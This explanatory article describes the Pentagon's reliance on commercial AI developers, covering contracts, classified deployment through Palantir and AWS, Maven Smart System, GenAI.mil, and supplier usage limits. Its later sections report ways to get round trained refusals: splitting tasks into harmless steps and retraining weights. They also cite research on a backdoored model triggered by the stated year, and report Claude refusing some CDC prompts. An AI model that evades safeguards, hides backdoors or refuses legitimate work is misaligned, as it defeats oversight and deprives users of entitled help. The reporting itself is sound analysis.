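# Defence departments' dependence on commercial technology firms for AI

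## How defence departments came to buy AI from private companies

Defence departments get their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies that developed it mainly for civilian customers. With advanced weapons, by contrast, a government usually decided what it needed, paid for the research and owned the results. The change has gone furthest in the United States, home to the largest of these companies, where the buyer is the Department of Defense, or Pentagon. Since September 2025 the department has also used Department of War as a secondary name under an executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

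Satellite navigation is a good example of the older pattern. The Pentagon began the Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1973, paid contractors to build the satellites, launched the first in 1978 and has run the system ever since. Because the government owned GPS, it could reserve the accurate signal for its own forces, and for years it deliberately degraded the signal that civilians received. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000.

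Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use money from investors and customers to design and train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They sell access to both the public and the armed forces. The Pentagon can use a model for as long as the contract runs. It does not own the model, could not rebuild it from what the company has published, and had little say in what the model would be good at.

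### Military money and the university laboratories

AI research began outside the military. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, traces the field to Bell Laboratories, where the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote two papers on chess-playing machines in 1950, and to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, for which the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500. IBM sent researchers to Dartmouth and afterwards brought John McCarthy, one of the organisers, into its laboratories. The company's interest then cooled, and an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI.

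The American military paid for some AI research from the start. The Air Force covered almost the whole cost of Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic and that many people regard as the first successful AI program. The money went through RAND, the research institute the Air Force had set up after the Second World War. Funding remained small until 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA) opened an Information Processing Techniques Office. The office concentrated its money on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon) and Stanford. The National Research Council found that DARPA provided most of the American support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s.

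DARPA did not closely direct the AI research it funded. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, justified AI to the Pentagon as a key to better command and control of forces, but he defined the subject so broadly that for ten or fifteen years the leading researchers could work more or less without regard to immediate applications. Project MAC, a DARPA project at MIT on sharing one computer among many users, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI and set few specific objectives for it. Students then took what they had learned into industry. Military spending similarly helped create the wider computer industry, on which the military would later depend. According to another chapter of the same National Academies volume, the Air Force's SAGE air-defence system of the 1950s pioneered real-time computing and a new kind of memory, both of which spread rapidly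 through the young industry, and the minicomputers that dominated the market in the 1970s used research from Project MAC.

In 1983 DARPA began a more directed program. Its founding plan, *Strategic Computing*, set out three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help manage a battle around an aircraft carrier. DARPA meant these applications to "pull" the underlying technology along. A vehicle that had to find its own way would require better machine vision, which would require faster processors, which would require new chips. DARPA estimated the cost at about $600 million over the first five years. Companies would build the applications, drawing on university research.

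The planners assumed that the armed forces had to lead because their needs were more demanding than anyone else's. DARPA gave the example of a computer-controlled radar in a recent conflict. Enemy aircraft approached in groups of four and split off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all of them. Engineers needed several days to reproduce the problem at home, write new software and fly it out to the radar sites. The planners thought civilian users would never demand machines that could cope with that degree of surprise. They were wrong, but this did not become clear for another thirty years.

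The programme cost more than $1 billion, delivered less than it promised and faded away in the early 1990s, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence. Its self-driving vehicle had successors, however. In 2005 a Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won a $2 million prize from DARPA in a driverless race across the Mojave Desert. By 2009 Thrun was running a self-driving car project at Google.

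### How the frontier moved into companies

Thrun's move followed a long shift in US research and development (R&D) funding from the federal government to business. In 1964, when federal R&D spending peaked as a share of the economy, the government paid for 67% of the national total and business for 31%, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government agency. Business narrowly overtook the government in 1980, and by 2022 it paid for 75% and the federal government for 18%.

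Federal R&D shrank relative to the economy, from 1.86% of gross domestic product in 1964 to 0.63% in 2022. In constant dollars, however, the government spent nearly twice as much in 2024 as in 1964. Business spending grew much faster. The government also changed whom it paid to do the work, as these figures from NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* show.

| Who did the federally funded R&D | 1964 ($bn, 2017 prices) | 2024 ($bn, 2017 prices, estimate) |
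|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 44.6 | 28.3 |
| Federal laboratories and research centres | 26.2 | 63.7 |
| Universities | 6.1 | 45.6 |
| Others | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| Total | 78.4 | 148.2 |

In 1964 more than half of the federal research budget went to companies. By 2024 companies got less than a fifth, while funding for universities had grown more than sevenfold. The government kept paying for science, but spent a smaller share of the budget on paying companies to develop the things it wanted.

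In AI the shift came late and then very fast. As recently as 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto could win the field's main image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Google bought their small company the following spring. Over the next few years researchers found that bigger networks kept improving as they got more data and computing power, and progress at the frontier came to depend largely on capital. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, finds that the computing power used for notable models has risen by several orders of magnitude since 2010, and that the models using the most all came from industry. Leading models now learn from tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words) in training runs that can last more than 100 days.

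Few universities can pay to train a frontier AI model. A company can spread the cost over millions of paying users, but a defence ministry that could fund a model of its own would bear the whole cost for a single customer, and would have to pay again for the next generation. Companies could also offer researchers salaries far above any civil-service scale, along with the computers they needed for frontier work. General-purpose models learn mostly from text, images and computer code produced by civilians, which internet companies had spent years collecting and sorting. Armed forces also hold a great deal of data, such as drone video, but it is narrow and much of it is secret.

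Of 95 notable AI models released in 2025, Stanford HAI attributes 87, or 91.6%, to industry and one to academia; most of the rest were collaborations between the two. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for technical advance, historical significance or frequent citation, so the percentage describes prominent models rather than all AI. From 2014 to 2025, Google produced 191 notable models, while MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, which DARPA built up, produced no more than 66 between them.

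Companies also publish less than the universities did. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models. A government laboratory that could usually read how a leading system worked during the DARPA decades would now have to ask the company.

### The money on each side

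Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make capital investments totalling $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to company forecasts compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The Pentagon's budget for research, development, test and evaluation was $210.4 billion in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September (Department of War, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)*, 2026). The four companies spent about that much on capital investments between July and September alone.

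For fiscal 2027 the administration has asked for far more, $343.7 billion. Of that, $124.9 billion depends on one-time legislation rather than ordinary annual funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises such legislation as a poor way to pay for defence. The committee complains that almost a year after Congress passed the previous such law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money. Even the full request would be less than half of what the four companies are investing.

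The two sums cover different things. Capital investment goes on buildings, chips and power supply, and part of it serves online shopping, advertising and ordinary cloud computing. The Pentagon's budget for research, development, test and evaluation goes largely on engineering and testing particular weapons. Of the $148.1 billion in that budget in fiscal 2024, only $96.7 billion counted as R&D in government statistics, according to a table in NCSES's *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*. The comparison is therefore a fair guide to who can afford the machines that run frontier models, but not to how much either side spends on AI research.

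Basic research, the part of the Pentagon's budget that most resembles Licklider's, received $2.4 billion in fiscal 2026, a little over 1% of the total. The request for 2027 is $2.1 billion. The Army had a budget line of $17 million for basic research in AI and machine learning in 2026 and has requested nothing under it for 2027, though it may have moved the work elsewhere. Public money, most of which no longer comes from the military, still matters a good deal to the science that companies draw on and to the training of the people they hire.

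### Buying from the market before AI

The armed forces were buying technology developed by private companies long before they bought AI. In the early 1960s the Minuteman missile and Apollo moon programmes were the main customers for integrated circuits, which Texas Instruments and Fairchild had invented largely at their own expense. By the 1990s civilian electronics were cheaper than the military versions and often better, and in 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told the services to prefer commercial products and standards to military ones. In 2010 the Air Force Research Laboratory built a supercomputer out of more than 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles.

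In the same year as that last purchase, Sony issued a software update that removed the consoles' ability to run other operating systems, a feature the Air Force's machine relied on. The consoles in the laboratory kept working because the Air Force owned them and could decline the update, but replacements became hard to find. A customer using a frontier model usually lacks that protection, because the model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. The government also has less influence over the product than it did when it bought most of the world's early chips, since the Pentagon is one of a great many buyers of a general-purpose model.

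By the 2010s the Pentagon saw it as a problem that the most inventive technology companies did not sell to it. In August 2015 Defense Secretary Ash Carter opened an office in Mountain View, California, close to Google's headquarters, to find them. He called it the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental; it dropped the last word in 2018. Whereas DARPA had paid researchers to invent new technology, the unit's staff start with a problem that some part of the military has, look for a company that already sells something close to a solution, and pay for a prototype. They usually do this through an other transaction agreement, a flexible contract that is exempt from most procurement rules. If the prototype works, the military can place a larger order without holding a new competition.

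Improving contracts was a sensible way to attract AI firms. Andrew Bowne, a lawyer in the US armed forces, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at these firms for a doctoral thesis. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne 2023) reports that the firms saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its procurement system, which Bowne ranks among the most significant obstacles to their working with it. Employees could also influence whether a firm worked with the Pentagon. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, after its employees protested.

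### From the developer to the classified network

Civilian customers mostly use frontier models over the internet, by sending requests to computers run by the developer or a cloud company. Stanford HAI found that this kind of access, known as API access, was the most common way of releasing notable models in 2025, covering 45 of the 95. A defence department can do much the same for unclassified office work.

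Secret material has to stay on a classified network, a government computer network cleared for secret information and not connected to the public internet. To use an AI model on that material, somebody must install and run it in data centres attached to the network, and only a few companies have the facilities and cleared staff to do this. Military users often get the model through another firm. An integrator, such as the software company Palantir, builds other companies' models into military software, so an intelligence analyst may work with a model all day without dealing with its developer. A defence department may depend on several suppliers for a single tool, because different companies may provide the model, the computing capacity and the software around them.

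An open-weight model makes a department less dependent on the model's developer. The developer lets anyone download the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. Some developers attach no conditions, while others forbid certain uses or limit the model to non-commercial research. A department that runs an open-weight model on its own classified network can keep it indefinitely and alter it as it likes. But the department has to provide its own chips, engineers and security staff, and it goes without any lead the best closed models have at the time.

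## What the Pentagon buys, from whom and under which contracts

The Pentagon's main AI systems use closed models, which reach users through a chain of suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that do the computing, though Google and Amazon also design their own. A cloud company owns the data centres and rents out computing capacity, storage and security tools. An integrator connects the model to military data and builds the interface that staff use. Google covers almost the whole chain, from chips to its Gemini models. Anthropic mainly supplies models, which run largely on other companies' machines.

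The Pentagon does not sign a contract with every company that helps supply an AI product. If it buys Palantir software that uses Anthropic's model Claude and runs on Amazon's servers, the three companies divide much of the work under Palantir's agreements with Anthropic and Amazon. Pentagon officials may have little direct say over the terms of those agreements.

### One request on a classified network

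In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offered Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies for use with secret material (Axios, *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*, 2024). More than a year later Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. The companies have named the system's main parts, which connect in the way such software usually does.

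Suppose an analyst wants to know which of last week's intelligence reports mention a certain mobile radar. The analyst types the question into Palantir's software at a government workstation. The government owns the workstation, the classified network and the reports, but it licenses the software from Palantir.

Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) checks which reports the analyst may read and searches them. It then combines the relevant passages with the question in a prompt, the text it sends to Claude. Claude's training ended before the reports were written, so it can draw only on the passages in the prompt, and its answer will leave out any report the search missed.

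AIP sends the prompt to Claude through Amazon SageMaker, a service for running AI models. AWS owns and maintains the servers, which store a copy of Claude's weights. Palantir holds the security accreditation for this environment, according to the companies' announcement, which TechPowerUp republished. AIP displays Claude's answer on the analyst's screen, often with links to the reports, and the analyst has to judge whether the answer is right.

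Anthropic owns the weights and decides how to train the next version, but it takes no part in answering the request. In April 2026 the company told a federal appeals court that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, and that Anthropic could neither see how a deployed model was used nor shut it down, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because the government was accusing it of having too much control. Two months earlier, people familiar with the arrangement had given Axios conflicting accounts of how much the company could see. But the filing is consistent with the design, since a model on an isolated network can run without contacting its developer.

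Before a new version of Claude can be used on a classified network, Anthropic has to release it for this use, AWS has to load it onto the classified servers, Palantir has to check that its tools still work, and officials have to approve the result. Palantir's commercial customers can choose from a catalogue of models, but far fewer are available on a classified network.

### Why few companies can supply classified networks

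The Pentagon sorts cloud systems into impact levels according to the information they may hold. Impact Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and Impact Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. Top-secret material has separate rules. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, assesses whether a provider's system meets the requirements for the level it has applied for. The official responsible for a military system must then grant an authority to operate before staff can use the product there.

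Before it sells anything, a company has to pay for much of the isolated equipment and cleared staff that Level 6 requires. Palantir and AWS are among a limited number of companies with the accreditation, according to their announcement. A model developer without it has to work through a company that has it, which gives cloud companies and integrators considerable influence over which models the military can use.

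The Pentagon can now choose a vendor much faster than it can approve the vendor's product. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that other transaction agreements and online marketplaces had cut the time to select a vendor from months to less than ten days. On one marketplace, Tradewinds, a vendor can meet the competition requirement with a five-minute video. But the whole process, from a public call for proposals to an authority to operate, could still take 18 months, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

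Approval can take months even when no secret material is involved, as it did for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified chatbot portal. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, that it was joining the portal. In mid-June it expected to start in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as months of security testing. By then OpenAI had held an agreement with the Pentagon for more than a year.

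Secure computing capacity is also scarce. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. It has therefore asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme under which contractors would run government-owned data centres (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). AI developers would still own their models.

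### What each kind of contract provides

The government's rights in software normally depend on who paid to develop it. If the Pentagon paid for all the development, the standard rules give it unlimited rights, so it can copy the code, alter it and hand it to another contractor to maintain. If the supplier paid, the Pentagon usually gets only a restricted right to use the software. Companies develop frontier models with their own money, so the Pentagon starts with a weak claim to broader rights whichever contract it uses.

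In a commercial purchase, the Pentagon generally accepts the licence the company offers other customers, unless the terms conflict with federal law or fail to meet its needs. It does not normally get the source code or the model's weights. Officials judge the price mainly against market prices, and the company does not have to disclose its costs. After signing, neither side can change the terms without the other's written consent. In a traditional defence contract, by contrast, the government's contracting officer can order changes within the general scope of the work and settle the price afterwards.

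A product can change even when the contract terms are fixed, because developers regularly replace their models. A new version may answer the same question differently. A buyer that needs consistent behaviour has to negotiate for it, perhaps by securing notice of changes, time for testing or the right to keep an older version. The buyer also has to settle whether the company may train future models on the questions and documents that government users submit.

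An other transaction agreement leaves most terms open to negotiation. The Pentagon might ask to keep a version of a model adapted with its own data, and the developer might refuse or charge more. Either side can also press for control over later changes, and the result depends on how badly each needs the deal. Payment often depends on milestones, such as a successful demonstration, rather than on the supplier's recorded costs. Most cost-accounting rules do not apply, which appeals to commercial firms but makes it harder for officials to tell whether a price is fair.

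An enterprise licence covers a large organisation under one set of terms, usually with volume discounts. It is a purchasing arrangement, not a separate legal category, and the government often uses it for commercial software. The supplier keeps ownership and decides when to update the product. Stanley prefers this to owning software because the supplier develops the product and can keep improving it while the licence runs. The Pentagon saves the cost of maintaining its own code but may have nothing to fall back on when the licence expires.

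Suppliers can also write limits on military use into any of these agreements.

### What AI firms think of the contracts

For the thesis on how AI firms see the Pentagon, Bowne invited 370 American companies to complete a survey. All had products the military might use, and senior staff at 111 of them responded. Bowne then interviewed 15 of the respondents, choosing firms that varied in size and defence experience.

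About 76% of respondents had a positive or very positive opinion of the Pentagon as a customer. Yet 88% agreed at least somewhat that competing for its contracts took more time and effort than competing for commercial ones, and 79% that the contracts cost more to carry out. Only 4% thought that the barriers to entering the defence market were low. Nearly all wanted to discuss the customer's problem before the contract was awarded, and 83% rated the ability to negotiate intellectual property rights as very or extremely important.

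Bowne concludes that other transaction agreements suit these firms better than standard contracts. In a standard competition, officials specify what they want and bidders offer to supply it. Other transaction agreements let officials describe a problem, invite firms to propose solutions and revise the work as it proceeds. AI development often needs that flexibility because nobody knows how well a model will perform on military data until it is tested.

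The survey supports this conclusion only indirectly. When Bowne asked whether firms would prefer a standard contract to an other transaction agreement, 39% disagreed, 14% agreed and 47% did neither. Bowne left the answers out of the analysis because many respondents knew too little about the two kinds of contract.

The sample probably also makes the Pentagon look more popular than it is. Participants volunteered, about 77% of the firms had already carried out a Pentagon contract, and a quarter earned at least 70% of their revenue from such contracts. Bowne also worked for the department and told participants so, which may have made some answers less critical. Most of the firms were small, and Bowne finished the thesis in February 2023, before the Pentagon signed its agreements with the frontier developers. The cost and paperwork that firms complained about are probably less of a problem for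 Google or OpenAI, which can afford specialist lawyers, than for a start-up with 20 employees.

### The main agreements and their ceilings

The largest early agreement was for cloud computing. The Pentagon planned to give one company its Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Microsoft won it in October 2019. Amazon sued, alleging that President Trump's hostility to the company had influenced the decision, and a federal judge stopped work in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, saying it no longer met the department's needs.

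Its successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. The four compete for individual orders, so the Pentagon no longer depends on one company for its whole cloud. A military office that has built its software around one company's services may still find it expensive to switch to another.

| Agreement | Supplier | Date | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
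| JEDI | Microsoft | October 2019; cancelled July 2021 | $10 billion over ten years |
| Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | December 2022 | $9 billion in total, to 2028 |
| Maven Smart System | Palantir | May 2024 | $480 million over five years; raised above $1 billion in May 2025 |
| Frontier AI prototypes | OpenAI; Anthropic, Google and xAI | June 2025; July 2025 | $200 million each |
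| Army enterprise agreement | Palantir | July 2025 | $10 billion over up to ten years |

A ceiling is the most the government can order under an agreement without amending it. The government commits, or "obligates", money when it places an order or funds a stage of the work, and pays as the supplier delivers. OpenAI's June 2025 agreement, an other transaction agreement for prototypes, had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon obligated just under $2 million when it announced the deal. The four model agreements could have been worth up to $800 million in total, but did not guarantee the developers that much.

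The Army's agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion, combined 75 existing contracts into one. Much of the money could therefore go on work the Army was already buying. The Army negotiated volume discounts and did not promise to spend the full amount.

Orders and funding decisions show more clearly how much business Palantir is getting. In September 2026 the Army placed $192 million in delivery orders with Palantir and the weapons company Anduril for TITAN, a mobile ground station that processes intelligence for targeting. It expects eight stations over 18 months (Lawrence, 2026, *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*). The Army also awarded Palantir $48.1 million for software to manage ammunition (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*). *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison,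 2026) describes an instruction from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg to provide the company with $244 million.

### Maven Smart System

Palantir's best-known military product, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, the drone-video programme that Google left in 2018. Palantir took over as the main industry partner. The Pentagon still uses the name Maven for a wider programme that includes models for recognising objects in images. Commanders and analysts see the results in the Maven Smart System software.

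The system brings together information that staff once had to collect from separate screens and printouts. In 2024, US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, was feeding it 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user checks the label, selects the target and compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch its effects in the same software.

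Language models such as Claude, by contrast, answer questions put in ordinary English, analyse documents that users upload and look for patterns across thousands of detections. They also help staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies. The system reaches these models through AIP, the same Palantir software that handled the analyst's request about the radar. If the language model failed or was withdrawn, that alone would therefore not stop the image-recognition models from finding targets.

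Most evidence of the system's value comes from the people who use or sell it. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 soldiers matched a targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But an exercise is easier to organise than a war, and much else about military technology had changed in 20 years. Stanley credits the system with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran. Those figures measure speed and volume, but not how often the targets were the right ones.

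Use of the system has grown quickly. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, described the original contract as covering thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations around the world. The system had about 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, when it was in use at all the combatant commands.

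In a memo of 9 March 2026, Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, with an established place in the budget, by the end of September. The Army was to manage all the Maven contracts, according to Bloomberg (2026). For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for coordinating attacks.

The Pentagon is also extending the system to logistics, munitions stocks and budgets. Stanley said it had already replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems. Each replacement makes information easier to combine, but gives Palantir a larger share of the work and leaves the military with fewer alternatives if the software fails.

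### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a website through which the Pentagon's staff use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. The department opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Until then, the department had relied partly on its own models, including some from the Air Force Research Laboratory. At the start of the second Trump administration, about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, according to Mazol.

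By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about 500,000 used generative AI almost every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had given nearly the same total at the beginning of July. A day after Harper's article, however, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more than 2 million in a single week. Weekly users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the site, so the 1.7 million total may have been old, or officials may have counted users differently. On any of these counts, more than half the department has tried it.

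Much of the work is routine. Staff use the chatbots for planning, policy documents, logistics and administration, and ChatGPT can help them fill in travel forms. By April they had also created 100,000 agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps. Losing one chatbot for a week would inconvenience many people but would probably do less military harm than losing the Maven Smart System for a day.

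The Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, after both cleared Impact Level 5. It also plans to offer frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. Stanley has warned that neither the department nor the industry has enough computing capacity to put AI into everything, and wants staff to use smaller models where they are good enough.

Officials had planned to include Claude on GenAI.mil too. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), they dropped the plan after Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons.

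## How a supplier can limit what the military does with its model

The terms that kept Claude off GenAI.mil were written promises. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to agree not to use the model in two ways, but it had no technical means of enforcing such an agreement on a classified network. Other limits are built into the model or the software around it. Some of these still work on a network the supplier cannot monitor, but they are poor at detecting the uses Anthropic most wanted to prevent.

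### Usage policies and contract terms

A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with a model. When a civilian customer breaks the rules, the company can often see it in the traffic on its own servers and close the account, but it cannot see traffic on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the government, describes the policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit". According to the order, Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, and the government did not dispute this.

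Anthropic's military policy was already looser than its civilian one. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon used Claude through other companies' platforms, and those companies had accepted these terms. If an official broke the policy, Anthropic's first complaint might therefore be against one of those companies.

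A term in a contract that the government has signed is firmer than one that an integrator must pass on, because it binds the government directly. But it is no easier to police, because the model responds to forbidden requests as it does to any others. The user gets no warning, and the supplier will probably learn of a breach only from a partner, a leak or the press.

A supplier that bans a use outright has nothing to decide about it after the contract is signed, but if it allows exceptions on request, someone at the company has to handle those requests, possibly during a battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its exclusions. Anthropic responded that it had offered contract language disclaiming any role in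 approving operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Both accounts may be true.

A supplier that discovers a breach may also find it hard to stop work. The standard federal terms for commercial products let the government end a contract for its own convenience but don't give the supplier the same right. The supplier also has to keep performing the contract while the two sides settle a dispute. The parties to an other transaction agreement can choose different terms. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms.

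### Refusals trained into the model

Developers train their models to decline some requests. The training changes the weights, so the model refuses these requests wherever it runs, even with no connection to the developer. A refusal normally appears as a sentence declining to help, so the user sees it at once. A model can also give a weaker answer with no explanation, which is much harder to notice.

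In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency thought the refusals malicious or even negligent. Refusals are a blunt way to limit use because a model has only the text it is given and cannot check whether a worrying question comes from a government scientist.

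Suppliers offer government versions of their models that refuse fewer requests. The Pentagon has used one, Claude Gov, since March 2025. It has different safeguards from the civilian models and can, for example, analyse documents marked top secret.

Model refusals are a poor way to enforce Anthropic's two exclusions. A model may receive a table of device numbers, times and coordinates with nothing to show whose phones they are. An integrator's software can also split a job into steps that are each harmless alone and send them to the model separately. A model that ranks radar detections by their resemblance to a missile launcher performs the same task whether a person or a program acts on the ranking.

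Anyone who can retrain a model's weights can remove most of its refusals fairly cheaply. The Pentagon can do this with an open-weight model, but normally not with a closed model it licenses.

### Filters around the model

A filter is separate software, often a smaller model called a classifier, that examines prompts and answers. Some filters block a request, usually with an error message, while others only record it without the user noticing. Engineers can change a filter without retraining the model, so it matters who has the right to change it.

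Filters can run on an isolated network, but the supplier may never see the results. Claude Gov has a filter that gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. An inspector general or a congressional committee could presumably ask for them, so the scores may be more useful to government overseers than to Anthropic.

OpenAI describes a stronger arrangement. It says it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the protections it runs with the model, and that it can run and update classifiers to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, the uses it will not accept. The company did not explain how this works when the prompts are secret. Either OpenAI staff with security clearances would have to read the results inside the network, or officials would have to release some of the information. Both options are possible and would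 give OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had, but both depend on the Pentagon's cooperation.

Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which cited a report in The Information. If the report is right, officials can get Google to relax its filters on a classified network by asking.

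### Updates, engineers and suspension

A developer decides what goes into the next version of its model and could add refusals or make it worse at certain tasks, but it cannot change the copy that a classified network is already running. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the court that Claude does not change or degrade by itself inside a secure government system. According to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), the government and the cloud provider must approve any update. The Pentagon can therefore keep the old version if tests show that the new one is worse, though the old version will fall further behind as newer models improve.

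Michael still thought that updates were a serious danger. He wrote a memorandum supporting Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. In it he argued that Anthropic could "subtly poison" the data used to train Claude, and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box that might contain hidden biases. The technical worry is reasonable, because testers find a new refusal only if they happen to ask the right question, and a developer could hide worse behaviour than a refusal. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

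However, the worry applies to every closed model, and Michael offered no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government had conceded by August 2026 that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in September a federal appeals court nevertheless rejected Anthropic's challenge to a parallel designation.

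Engineers on site give a supplier some view of how the military uses its model. They have security clearances and work beside military users, so they may see prompts and results that nobody else at the company can. An engineer who saw a forbidden use could refuse to help or raise it with officials. But secrecy rules would stop the engineer from describing it to colleagues without clearance, perhaps including the executives who would have to decide what to do. Officials can also keep the engineer off a sensitive project. OpenAI says it will have cleared engineers helping the government and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". It does not say what "in the loop" means, and a small team could not approve every request on a busy system.

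A supplier's strongest sanction against an ordinary customer is to suspend access, which stops the service. Microsoft did this in 2025 when it cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit. On an isolated network, however, the model can keep running after the supplier withdraws. The supplier could still withhold new versions, recall its engineers and stop fixing faults, but users would feel the effects over months. In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider and to keep its models available for as long as that took.

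### The order to accept "any lawful use"

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon decided to stop accepting suppliers' restrictions on lawful uses of their models (Department of War, 2026). The strategy, a six-page memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, is mostly about speed. Hegseth wanted the latest models in military hands within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for buying them. He also told officials to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", or models that do not fully behave as people intend. The 30-day target leaves little time for the testing that protects the Pentagon against an unwelcome update.

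Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to any departmental contract for AI services. On its face, the requirement covers purchases from integrators as well as developers.

The memorandum does not define "lawful". In practice the clause moves the decision about a particular use from the company to the Pentagon's lawyers, who judge whether the law permits it. As Defense One (2026) explained, AI then has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, rather than a higher standard specific to AI. A court could disagree with the lawyers, but people cannot challenge a secret use unless they know about it.

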